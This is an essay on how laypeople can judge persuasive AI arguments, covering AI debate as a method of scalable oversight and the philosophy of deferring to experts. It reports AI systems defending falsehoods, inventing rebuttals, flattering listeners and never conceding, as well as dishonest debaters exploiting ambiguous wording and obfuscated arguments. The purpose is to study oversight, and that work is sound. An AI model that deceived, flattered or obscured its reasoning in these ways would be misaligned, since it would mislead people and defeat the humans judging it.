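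In the experiment with people, 749 American adults each rated 20 claims about recent events. The uncertain benefit described earlier came almost entirely from unfamiliar claims, and the estimated benefit for familiar ones was only 0.04 points. The full briefing did not make people more cynical about true claims. Their average belief in those claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 on the seven-point scale whichever briefing they received. A reminder to think about accuracy had no detectable effect on unfamiliar claims, presumably because people knew few facts they could apply.

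Participants rarely mentioned the strategies they had learned. After the full briefing, they named one in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% without a briefing. More people dropped out of the groups that studied strategies (15% against 8%), so those who remained may have been more motivated.

### What a result on a language model shows about people

The researchers gave the same briefings to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They had it answer as 50 different American adults, based on real survey responses, and rate 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its training data ended. Without a briefing, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones. The full briefing widened the gap to 2.06 points.

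The researchers compared the full briefing with the reminder alone to isolate the effect of knowing the strategies. Knowing them added 1.24 points on false claims for which the model reported no factual basis, and 0.87 points where it reported general knowledge of the topic. The researchers suggest that cues about persuasion substitute for missing facts.

The model may have improved more where it knew less simply because it had believed more of those falsehoods to begin with, so its ratings had more room to fall. Both figures use the same 40 true claims, so the difference between them comes from the false ones. Before any briefing, the model gave an average rating of about 3.75 to the false claims it knew nothing about and 2.76 to the others. The full briefing lowered these averages to about 3.03 and 2.23, which are drops of 26% and 30% of the distance to the bottom of the scale. A measure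 based only on how the model ranked the claims also improved more where the model knew less. This is some evidence against the explanation, though that measure also leaves more room for improvement where the model starts out worse.

A result like this can show that the claims contained usable cues, because a reader who applied the briefing to every claim could tell them apart better, but it can't show how many people would apply it that way. The model listed the strategies it detected before each rating, without fatigue or boredom. It gained 1.29 points from the full briefing, more than five times the 0.23 points that people gained. Its 50 characters were all the same model with different instructions, so their close agreement isn't evidence that 50 real people would agree.

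Even among models, the benefit could depend on the reminder. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, learned the strategies without the reminder, it became less likely to accept true claims but no less likely to accept false ones. On claims it had no information about, the gap between true and false claims fell from 0.88 points to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96.

The claims may have made the task easier for both people and models. Another AI model, GPT-4o, wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. So some of what the briefing helped readers notice may have been the difference in style between a chatbot and a news report. That difference would disappear if the same AI system argued for both true and false claims.

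### AI arguments without warning signs

The researchers also gave the playbook to an AI model that was writing falsehoods. Simulated readers then found its claims more believable, and their average rating rose from 2.68 to as much as 2.94, but briefing the readers more than cancelled the gain. The test favoured the briefed readers because the writer was using the strategies they had learned to spot. A writer told to avoid those strategies would have been harder to defend against.

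Source checks are also much less useful when the source is an AI system. A reader can look up who made a chatbot and how reliable it is on average. But the same chatbot may defend a true claim in one conversation and a false one in the next, so knowing which chatbot made a claim doesn't help the reader judge whether that claim is true. People became warier of a bad advisor when they got feedback on its past answers, but someone who knows the right answers has to provide that feedback.

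Suppose a chatbot repeats the earlier argument that boiling makes the soup safe because it kills *Staphylococcus aureus*, and leaves out the toxin. It links to a food safety agency. The reader confirms that the agency is reputable and that the linked page says boiling kills the bacteria. She searches for the same statement and finds other good sources that agree. She also checks the answer for fearmongering, conspiracy theories and fabrication, and finds none. Every check makes her more confident, but the soup can still make her ill. A search for the toxin would have warned her, but she doesn't know that there is one.

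## A second AI arguing the other side

A second AI system that knows as much as the chatbot and has the job of opposing it could tell the reader about the toxin. When the chatbot says that boiling makes the soup safe, the second system replies that boiling doesn't destroy the toxin. The reader can then look up whether that's true, even though she knows no microbiology.

In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Jones and colleagues found that when listeners are unsure, a single AI persuader is little more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. In a debate, however, an AI that lies faces an opponent that can recognise the lie.

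Someone who hears only one argument has to check every premise and guess what the argument leaves out. A judge who hears a debate can focus on where the two sides disagree and assume that whatever neither side disputes is probably true. General suspicion doesn't help the judge, because rejecting one answer means accepting the other, so accuracy reflects truth discernment (the ability to tell true claims from false ones) rather than overall belief (the tendency to accept claims whether or not they are true).

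### An exchange about melting ice

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe tests of debate at OpenAI in 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters understood the physics problems they argued about, but the judges found the problems confusing. One problem was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same.

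One side might begin by claiming that the water level falls when the ice melts, because the bubble takes up room under the water and that room disappears when the air escapes. The other side might reply that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the bubble weighs almost nothing, so it only makes the ice float higher. Ice weighing 920 grams pushes aside 920 millilitres of water, with or without a bubble, and melts into 920 millilitres, so the level stays the same.

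The two sides now disagree only about whether a bubble makes floating ice push aside more water. The judge can test this in a kitchen by floating a closed, empty jar in a full bowl and weighing the water that spills. The spilled water will weigh as much as the jar, although the jar is mostly air. A judge who has only the text of the debate needs to know something about floating objects to choose between the two sides' statements.

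The real debates were messier. In one, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied, and the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Ambiguous words also caused trouble. According to Barnes and colleagues' write-up, "the iceberg" can mean the ice with or without the air inside it, and a dishonest debater could switch between these meanings depending on which claim was being challenged. Early debates did not work reliably even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

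### Judges who could not see the text

Debate did better on an easier task. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who could read the story defended different answers. They could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. Most of the participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

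Judges chose the right answer in 84% of these debates, compared with 74% of the time in consultancy, where a single adviser defends an answer that is wrong half the time (p = .04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, accuracy did not differ reliably between the two conditions (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy).

AI debaters did better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used similar stories and also verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question. In tests with AI judges, choosing the most persuasive arguments for each side made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

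These judges didn't have the story, but they knew enough to understand it. If the software verifies a quotation in which the captain leaves the ship before the explosion, any reader can see that he didn't die in the explosion. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

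A quotation can sometimes supply a missing technical fact, just as it can supply a missing passage of a story. The soup reader needs only one sentence from a food safety agency about the toxin. But a quotation can't provide the training a person needs to see whether a fact applies. Even with access to the whole web, the outsiders who attempted GPQA's science questions did little better than guess. They probably found many true sentences without knowing which ones mattered or how to combine them. Khan and colleagues add that an AI system may know things it can't easily support with a source. Barnes and colleagues had also tried hidden texts, but moved to physics partly because they wanted judges to face unfamiliar concepts.

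### People judging unfamiliar claims

Two later studies come closer to testing people who lack expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims about the virus before and after three rounds of argument, and could ask questions during the rounds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked about developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again.

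| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 68, each judging several claims | 507 across five conditions |
| Topics | 121 claims about COVID-19 | 10 developments in science and technology |
| AI debaters | GPT-4o, with reference sources | Claude Opus 4.5, without privileged sources |
| Accuracy before and after debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Accuracy before and after consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

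The studies share no data. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from CheckCOVID, a collection that experts had checked against journal articles, while Carro and colleagues wrote their own. The studies also used different AI debaters and recruited participants separately. But Carro and colleagues took from the earlier study the idea of comparing people with accurate and mistaken beliefs, and both studies used the same kind of consultancy. This consultancy makes the adviser wrong half the time, so both studies compare debate with an unusually bad adviser.

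In the COVID-19 study, debate seems to have helped judges keep right answers more than it helped them correct wrong ones. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, where they heard from a single adviser. They switched from wrong to right in about 15.5% of both. Debate's 15-point lead in this group therefore came entirely from judges who kept a correct answer they might have abandoned in a consultancy. Among sceptics, debate's lead was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

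The 16-point gain on unfamiliar topics is less impressive than it seems, because the final score of 57.6% isn't reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The reported percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, a sample small enough that the final score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct.

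Members of two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate probably helps people who know almost nothing about a topic, but the three groups' combined final accuracy was still a little under 60%.

The judges of COVID-19 claims were more accurate, but they had lived through the pandemic and were right 63% of the time before any debate. Their debaters could also cite sources. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered, or whether the claims were easier to judge.

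### When a judge can use a critic's objection

In Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judges, reading a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had earlier tested AI judges with and without texts hidden from the judge, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the debaters had no hidden information.

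*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps weak judges. The experiments used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right.

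The table compares debate with a consultancy that had no critic. The gains are in percentage points on a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
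| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so it depends partly on them. In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. These two differences occurred together, so the study can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

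Checking an objection can take much less ability than solving the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, yet it gained 14 points from debate. If a critic objects that a proposed rule doesn't fit one of the grids, the judge can check this by applying the rule to that grid, using only the information in the puzzle.

For a technical claim, the same check often requires domain knowledge. The soup reader, however careful, is in the same position as the judges that summarised objections unless she can look up whether the toxin survives boiling. Debate can reduce what she needs to know from a whole subject to a single point, but she still has to be able to check it.

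### When the listener cannot check the deciding step

The main objection to debate is that the judge may be unable to evaluate the point that decides it. Suppose the chatbot says that ten minutes of boiling breaks the toxin apart, and its opponent says that the toxin's structure resists heat. Both explanations sound plausible, and without a trustworthy source the judge has to guess. Michael and colleagues warned that some debates might end in a stalemate because the arguments were too complex for the judge.

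Presentation may then determine which side the judge believes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

The true side might still have an advantage if AI systems argue better for what they hold to be true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that four models won more debates when they defended positions they had consistently chosen beforehand. However, the debates were about moral and other contested questions, and another AI model judged them. When an AI model compared individual arguments, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's own position.

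Supporters of debate reply that the debaters can keep narrowing a dispute until a layperson can check what remains. In Barnes and colleagues' later rules, each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, and the opponent objects to some of them. The next round concerns only one of these objections, and the judge's verdict on the last round decides the whole debate.

An example in their write-up starts with the false claim that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The dishonest debater says that five of them are no greater than 10, and the opponent objects that only four are. In the next round, the dishonest debater claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10. This would be true if "between" included 5, but then the argument would count 5 twice. The rules therefore allow the opponent to ask in advance what "between" means and to show the judge the answer. Once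 the dishonest debater says it excludes 5, the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, where 7 is the only prime.

Narrowing can make very long arguments manageable. If every claim rests on three others, ten rounds of division produce 59,049 (3^10) steps, but the judge follows one path through them and reads about 30 claims. Someone has to choose that path, so the method works only if the honest debater knows where the error is.

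In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Their example is a number so large that nobody can find its factors, although a quick test proves that it has some. A dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. They doubted that this trick would work, but believed they could construct similarly confusing arguments for every physics problem they were studying.

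Checking steps at random is little help. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge can check ten, the chance of finding it is 1%. In the other 99% of cases, every step the judge checks is correct, as it would be in an honest argument. The judge can't reject arguments for being long either, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't give steps that a layperson could verify. Some of that confidence comes from experience with many similar cases, which is hard to turn into an argument.

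In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a solution in which one debater divides the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to identify the false one. Their argument is mathematical, and people with no knowledge of a subject might still be unable to judge the parts.

There is little practical evidence for narrowing. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They tested their rules mostly among themselves. They thought that questioning debaters about their wording helped, but then encountered flaws that nobody could find. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first objection produced almost all of debate's benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. However, those rebuttals did not follow the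 narrowing rules, so the result is little evidence about whether narrowing works.

Some debates forbid unfamiliar premises. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the instructions for an AI judge of mathematical solutions allow it to accept standard undergraduate results without proof, but require it to reject any solution that relies on more advanced results without proving them. This rule stops a debater from winning with an invented theorem. It also makes the judge reject correct solutions that cite a real advanced theorem without proof, and it works only if the judge already knows undergraduate mathematics.

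## Whether to weigh the argument or defer

If the soup reader can't check the fact that decides a debate, she could ignore both arguments and accept what microbiologists say about the toxin. Philosophers disagree about whether non-specialists should weigh a technical argument on its merits or defer to experts. Experiments can test some of their premises, but they can't settle the whole question because it concerns what people ought to do.

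### The case for deference

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that these beliefs can still be rational, because a person has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. The soup reader has never tested the toxin, but she has reason to think that microbiologists have.

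Hardwig assumes that nobody has enough time, training and talent to examine the evidence for everything they believe. He also assumes that most beliefs in a complex society can't be irrational. If believing things on other people's authority were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which he considers absurd. Finally, he assumes that someone who has carried out a long, systematic inquiry is less likely to be wrong than someone who hasn't.

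Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Laypeople can raise objections, but experts have to decide whether they are good. The soup reader might point out that boiling destroys the toxin that causes botulism. This is true, but only someone who knows microbiology can say whether it matters here. It doesn't, because the two toxins respond differently to heat. If her objection still seems good to her after a microbiologist has rejected it, he thinks she should accept the microbiologist's answer.

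Experts defer to one another too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He does allow laypeople to reject an expert's view if they have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues.

*Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (Huemer, 2005) compares three strategies for an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a publicly debated issue. Under Credulity, the person finds out what most experts think and adopts their view. Under Skepticism, the person suspends judgment. Under Critical Thinking, the person examines the evidence and arguments and gives no weight to who endorses them.

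Huemer's main premise is that people should use the most reliable method they have. If one instrument is right 80% of the time and another 60%, a person who can use only one should choose the first, even if the second is their own eyes. He also assumes that experts are more reliable than ordinary people, because they know more about the issue and have spent longer on it.

When experts agree on a question, a layperson who thinks it through may reach the same answer and gain nothing. A layperson who reaches a different answer, or none, has probably made a mistake. When experts disagree, the question is probably too hard for a layperson as well, so suspending judgment is safer.

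A person could also combine the two methods. Suppose the experts are right 80% of the time, the reader's own reasoning is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the chance that the experts are right is:

If she agrees with them: (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 86%

If she disagrees with them: (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

She should follow the experts in both cases, so her own reasoning affects how confident she should be but never changes her answer. Huemer thinks even this small gain isn't worth the risk, because people tend to give their own impressions too much weight.

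Huemer also asks whether a philosophy professor should adopt a theory of ethics because a sincere student, trained in critical thinking, has studied it and decided it is true. Most professors would probably say no. But if the student's careful reasoning isn't reliable enough to convince the professor, Huemer sees no reason it should convince the student.

### Refusing to be moved by an argument

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reaches a similar view from experience. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other fringe authors, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe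 professors of archaeology.

Alexander argues that in a field he doesn't know, false arguments convince him as easily as true ones. He concludes that finding an argument convincing in such a field is no evidence that its conclusion is true, so he should keep the opinion he had before. He applies this mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere.

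He overstates the conclusion when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument was right. An argument that provides no evidence should leave his earlier probability unchanged, and that probability would rarely be zero.

His experience with fringe authors also suggests a way for people to test themselves. A reader could ask a chatbot to defend a claim and then to attack it in a separate conversation. If she finds both arguments convincing, she has little reason to trust her reaction to either.

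### What being persuaded is worth

Alexander's first premise can be more or less true. Being persuaded is a cue, like frightening language in a claim, and the same formula, known as Bayes' rule, shows how far it should move a person's opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(persuaded | true) / P(persuaded | false)

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true before and after the argument persuades someone. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 1 if Alexander's first premise is exactly true.

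In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI systems persuaded people 81% of the time when defending a true answer and 71% when defending a false one. The likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.71, or 1.14. Someone who starts from even odds should therefore be only about 53% sure of the answer after an AI system has persuaded them.

For human persuaders, the ratio is 0.65/0.33, or 1.97, which raises a 50% probability to about 66%. GPT-5's results in the same experiment raise it to about 55%, though the difference could be due to chance. Among moderately confident listeners, AI systems had almost no truth advantage, so Alexander's first premise was almost exactly true of them.

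Remaining unconvinced by an AI system's argument is stronger evidence of whether its answer is true than being convinced. The AI systems failed to persuade people 19% of the time when the answer was right and 29% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who starts at 50% and remains unconvinced should therefore lower the probability that the answer is true to about 40%.

The ratio may be so close to 1 partly because people respond to more than the argument, such as flattery, which an AI system can use just as easily when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues found that AI systems were more successful in conversations where they flattered the listener, even after accounting for their other tactics and whether the answer was true. The researchers didn't vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

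Starting from even odds makes sense only if the AI system is equally likely to defend a true or a false claim, as when a coin toss assigns its side. Outside an experiment, an AI system may usually argue for what is true. The table uses the same persuasion rates of 81% and 71% to show how strongly a reader with no opinion of her own should believe the system's claim.

| How often the AI system defends the truth | Before she hears the argument | If it persuades her | If it doesn't persuade her |
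|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 86% |

If the AI system defends the truth 90% of the time, she should probably believe its claim even when the argument leaves her unconvinced, because almost all her evidence comes from which side the system chose rather than from her reaction to the argument. Huemer's reasoning would then favour deferring to the system, provided it was more reliable than the other sources she could use.

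But she needs to know how often the system tells the truth about claims like this one. A chatbot that answers 90% of questions correctly might be much less reliable about a product its owner sells. The table also assumes the persuasion rates stay the same when the system chooses its own side. A deceptive system could choose falsehoods that are easy to defend, which would make being persuaded even weaker evidence.

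### Evidence about the adviser

Deference requires a way to tell which advisers deserve it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who has to choose between two self-described experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

| Kind of evidence | Example from a dispute about the soup |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One adviser answers every objection and the other answers none |
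| Agreement from other experts | Most microbiologists say that the toxin survives boiling |
| Other experts' assessments, including credentials | One adviser has a doctorate in microbiology |
| Interests and biases | One adviser sells the soup |
| Track record | One adviser's past warnings about food have proved correct |

Goldman describes two ways a novice can learn from experts' arguments. The direct way is to check whether the premises are true and support the conclusion. This is difficult because many of the premises are esoteric, meaning only experts can tell whether they are true. The indirect way is to look at how well each side handles objections. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing the subject.

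A persuasive AI system can handle objections well even when its claim is false, because it replies quickly and can invent a rebuttal when no true one exists. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer. It conceded in none of its 702 conversations, so waiting for it to run out of replies would not have exposed a false answer. Handling objections well is better evidence that a claim is true when the opponent is an equally capable AI system rather than a novice.

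Agreement from other experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her acceptance raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 80%. If a second expert is equally reliable and makes independent errors, the likelihood ratio for their agreement is 4 × 4 = 16, and the probability rises to 94%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the probability stays at 80%. Goldman shows that agreement also adds no evidence when the second expert repeats only some of the first expert's claims, as long as they are just as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one.

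An AI system can easily create the appearance of agreement by describing a consensus that doesn't exist or writing the same claim under many names. Even honest chatbots may agree because they learned from the same texts, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five microbiologists who ran separate experiments. The microbiologists' published work is also harder for an AI system to change, so readers can still discover a false claim of consensus by looking it up.

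Credentials are also easier to check than arguments. If an AI system cites a professor, the reader can find out whether the professor exists and made the statement. The system's own high scores on science tests are a kind of credential, but even genuine scores may not protect the reader, because a system that knows the right answer can still argue for the wrong one.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can find out who makes a chatbot and how the company earns money, but usually can't see the chatbot's instructions for a particular conversation. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people with feedback realised that the unreliable advisor was often wrong, but not why. On a seven-point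 scale, they gave similar ratings to honest error (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9), although the researchers had told the advisor to mislead them.

According to Goldman, experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people can't predict an eclipse decades ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A patient can't work out which of thousands of medicines will help but can often tell whether the one a doctor chose worked. A long run of such successes is very unlikely to be luck.

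A track record that other people had checked would be hard for a persuader to fake, but an AI system can earn one honestly and then use it to support a falsehood. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 24 people heard a false answer from an advisor that had been right four times, and 96% accepted it. In their fourth experiment, GPT-5 succeeded in 90% of final conversations after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, although about half of its final answers were false in both cases.

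*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgment when experts conflict. Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed. He notes, for example, that a juror cannot look up the track records of rival expert witnesses.

### Deference needs judgment too

Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies to Huemer that reasonable deference requires critical thinking, because people must first work out who the experts are and whether those experts agree. Huemer avoids most of this problem by defining experts as intelligent, well-informed people who have studied the issue at length. But Ritola's reply doesn't show that the soup reader should judge claims about toxins for herself, since she may be bad at that and still be good at finding out who has studied toxins.

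In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) argues that people with a high school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. They can use public information to rank scientists' expertise, giving the most weight to leading researchers in the field and much less to scientists from other fields. They can also look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations taken out of context, and check whether scientists submit their work to other experts and respond to criticism.

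One of Anderson's tests requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a critic says that no fossils show one species changing into another, and a palaeontologist describes a series that links four-legged animals to modern whales. If the critic just repeats the claim, anyone can see that the evidence hasn't been answered. Anderson calls this kind of repetition dialogic irrationality. But a critic who falsely replies that two of the animals in the series were reptiles passes the test, because the reply has the form of a rational answer.

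A persuasive AI system would nearly always pass this test, because it can produce a relevant reply to almost any objection. Anderson's other tests are more useful here, since they depend on records outside the conversation. For example, she recommends looking for reviews of published research, surveys of experts and reports from scientific academies.

Anderson applies her criteria for judging experts to global warming. A simple web search led her to a review of scientific papers in which 75% endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. Yet many Americans did not accept the scientific consensus. She attributes this to irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with one's values. So people who are able to choose trustworthy experts don't always do so.

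### When experts disagree or are wrong

Hardwig, Huemer and Anderson all advise laypeople to suspend judgment when experts are divided. But people often have to act before the experts agree. The reader with the soup must either eat it or throw it away, and she can decide by comparing how bad each mistake would be. If food poisoning would be 50 times as bad as wasting the soup, she should throw it away whenever the chance of illness is above 2%, even if she has no idea which adviser is right.

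Experts can also agree and be wrong, and if everyone always deferred to them, nobody would discover such errors. Alexander accepts this and is glad that some people still follow arguments wherever they lead. He thinks these people are more likely to end up believing nonsense, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

This is a reason for some people to examine the arguments, but a layperson who disagrees with the experts is still probably mistaken. Suppose the experts are wrong on 2% of questions, and a layperson who checks their conclusions correctly identifies 60% of the wrong ones and 60% of the right ones. When she decides that they are wrong, the chance that she is right is:

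(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.4) ≈ 3%

For an independent specialist who identifies 95% of each, the chance is about 28%. The layperson shouldn't reject the consensus because of her own doubts, but she can pass her objection to someone who can check it. She may also notice failures that take no expertise to see. If people keep getting ill from food that experts called safe, she has evidence against the experts without judging their arguments.

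Huemer makes an exception when ordinary people have good reason to think experts are too biased to examine the evidence fairly. He also considers the objection that his argument defeats itself. Most philosophers recommend critical thinking, so a layperson who defers to them should reject his conclusion. Huemer answers that he is addressing the philosophers, who are the experts on this question. If he convinces them, laypeople can defer to their new view.

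In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya objects that Huemer values critical thinking only as a reliable way to reach true beliefs. Vaidya links its value to forming and using a "critical identity", and discusses public issues such as health care and gun control. These issues involve values as well as facts, and Anderson points out that scientists have no special expertise about values. A citizen may therefore have good reason to work out her own position on gun control while deferring to researchers about its effects on crime. This reason for thinking an issue through oneself is much weaker when the question is purely factual, such as whether a toxin survives boiling.
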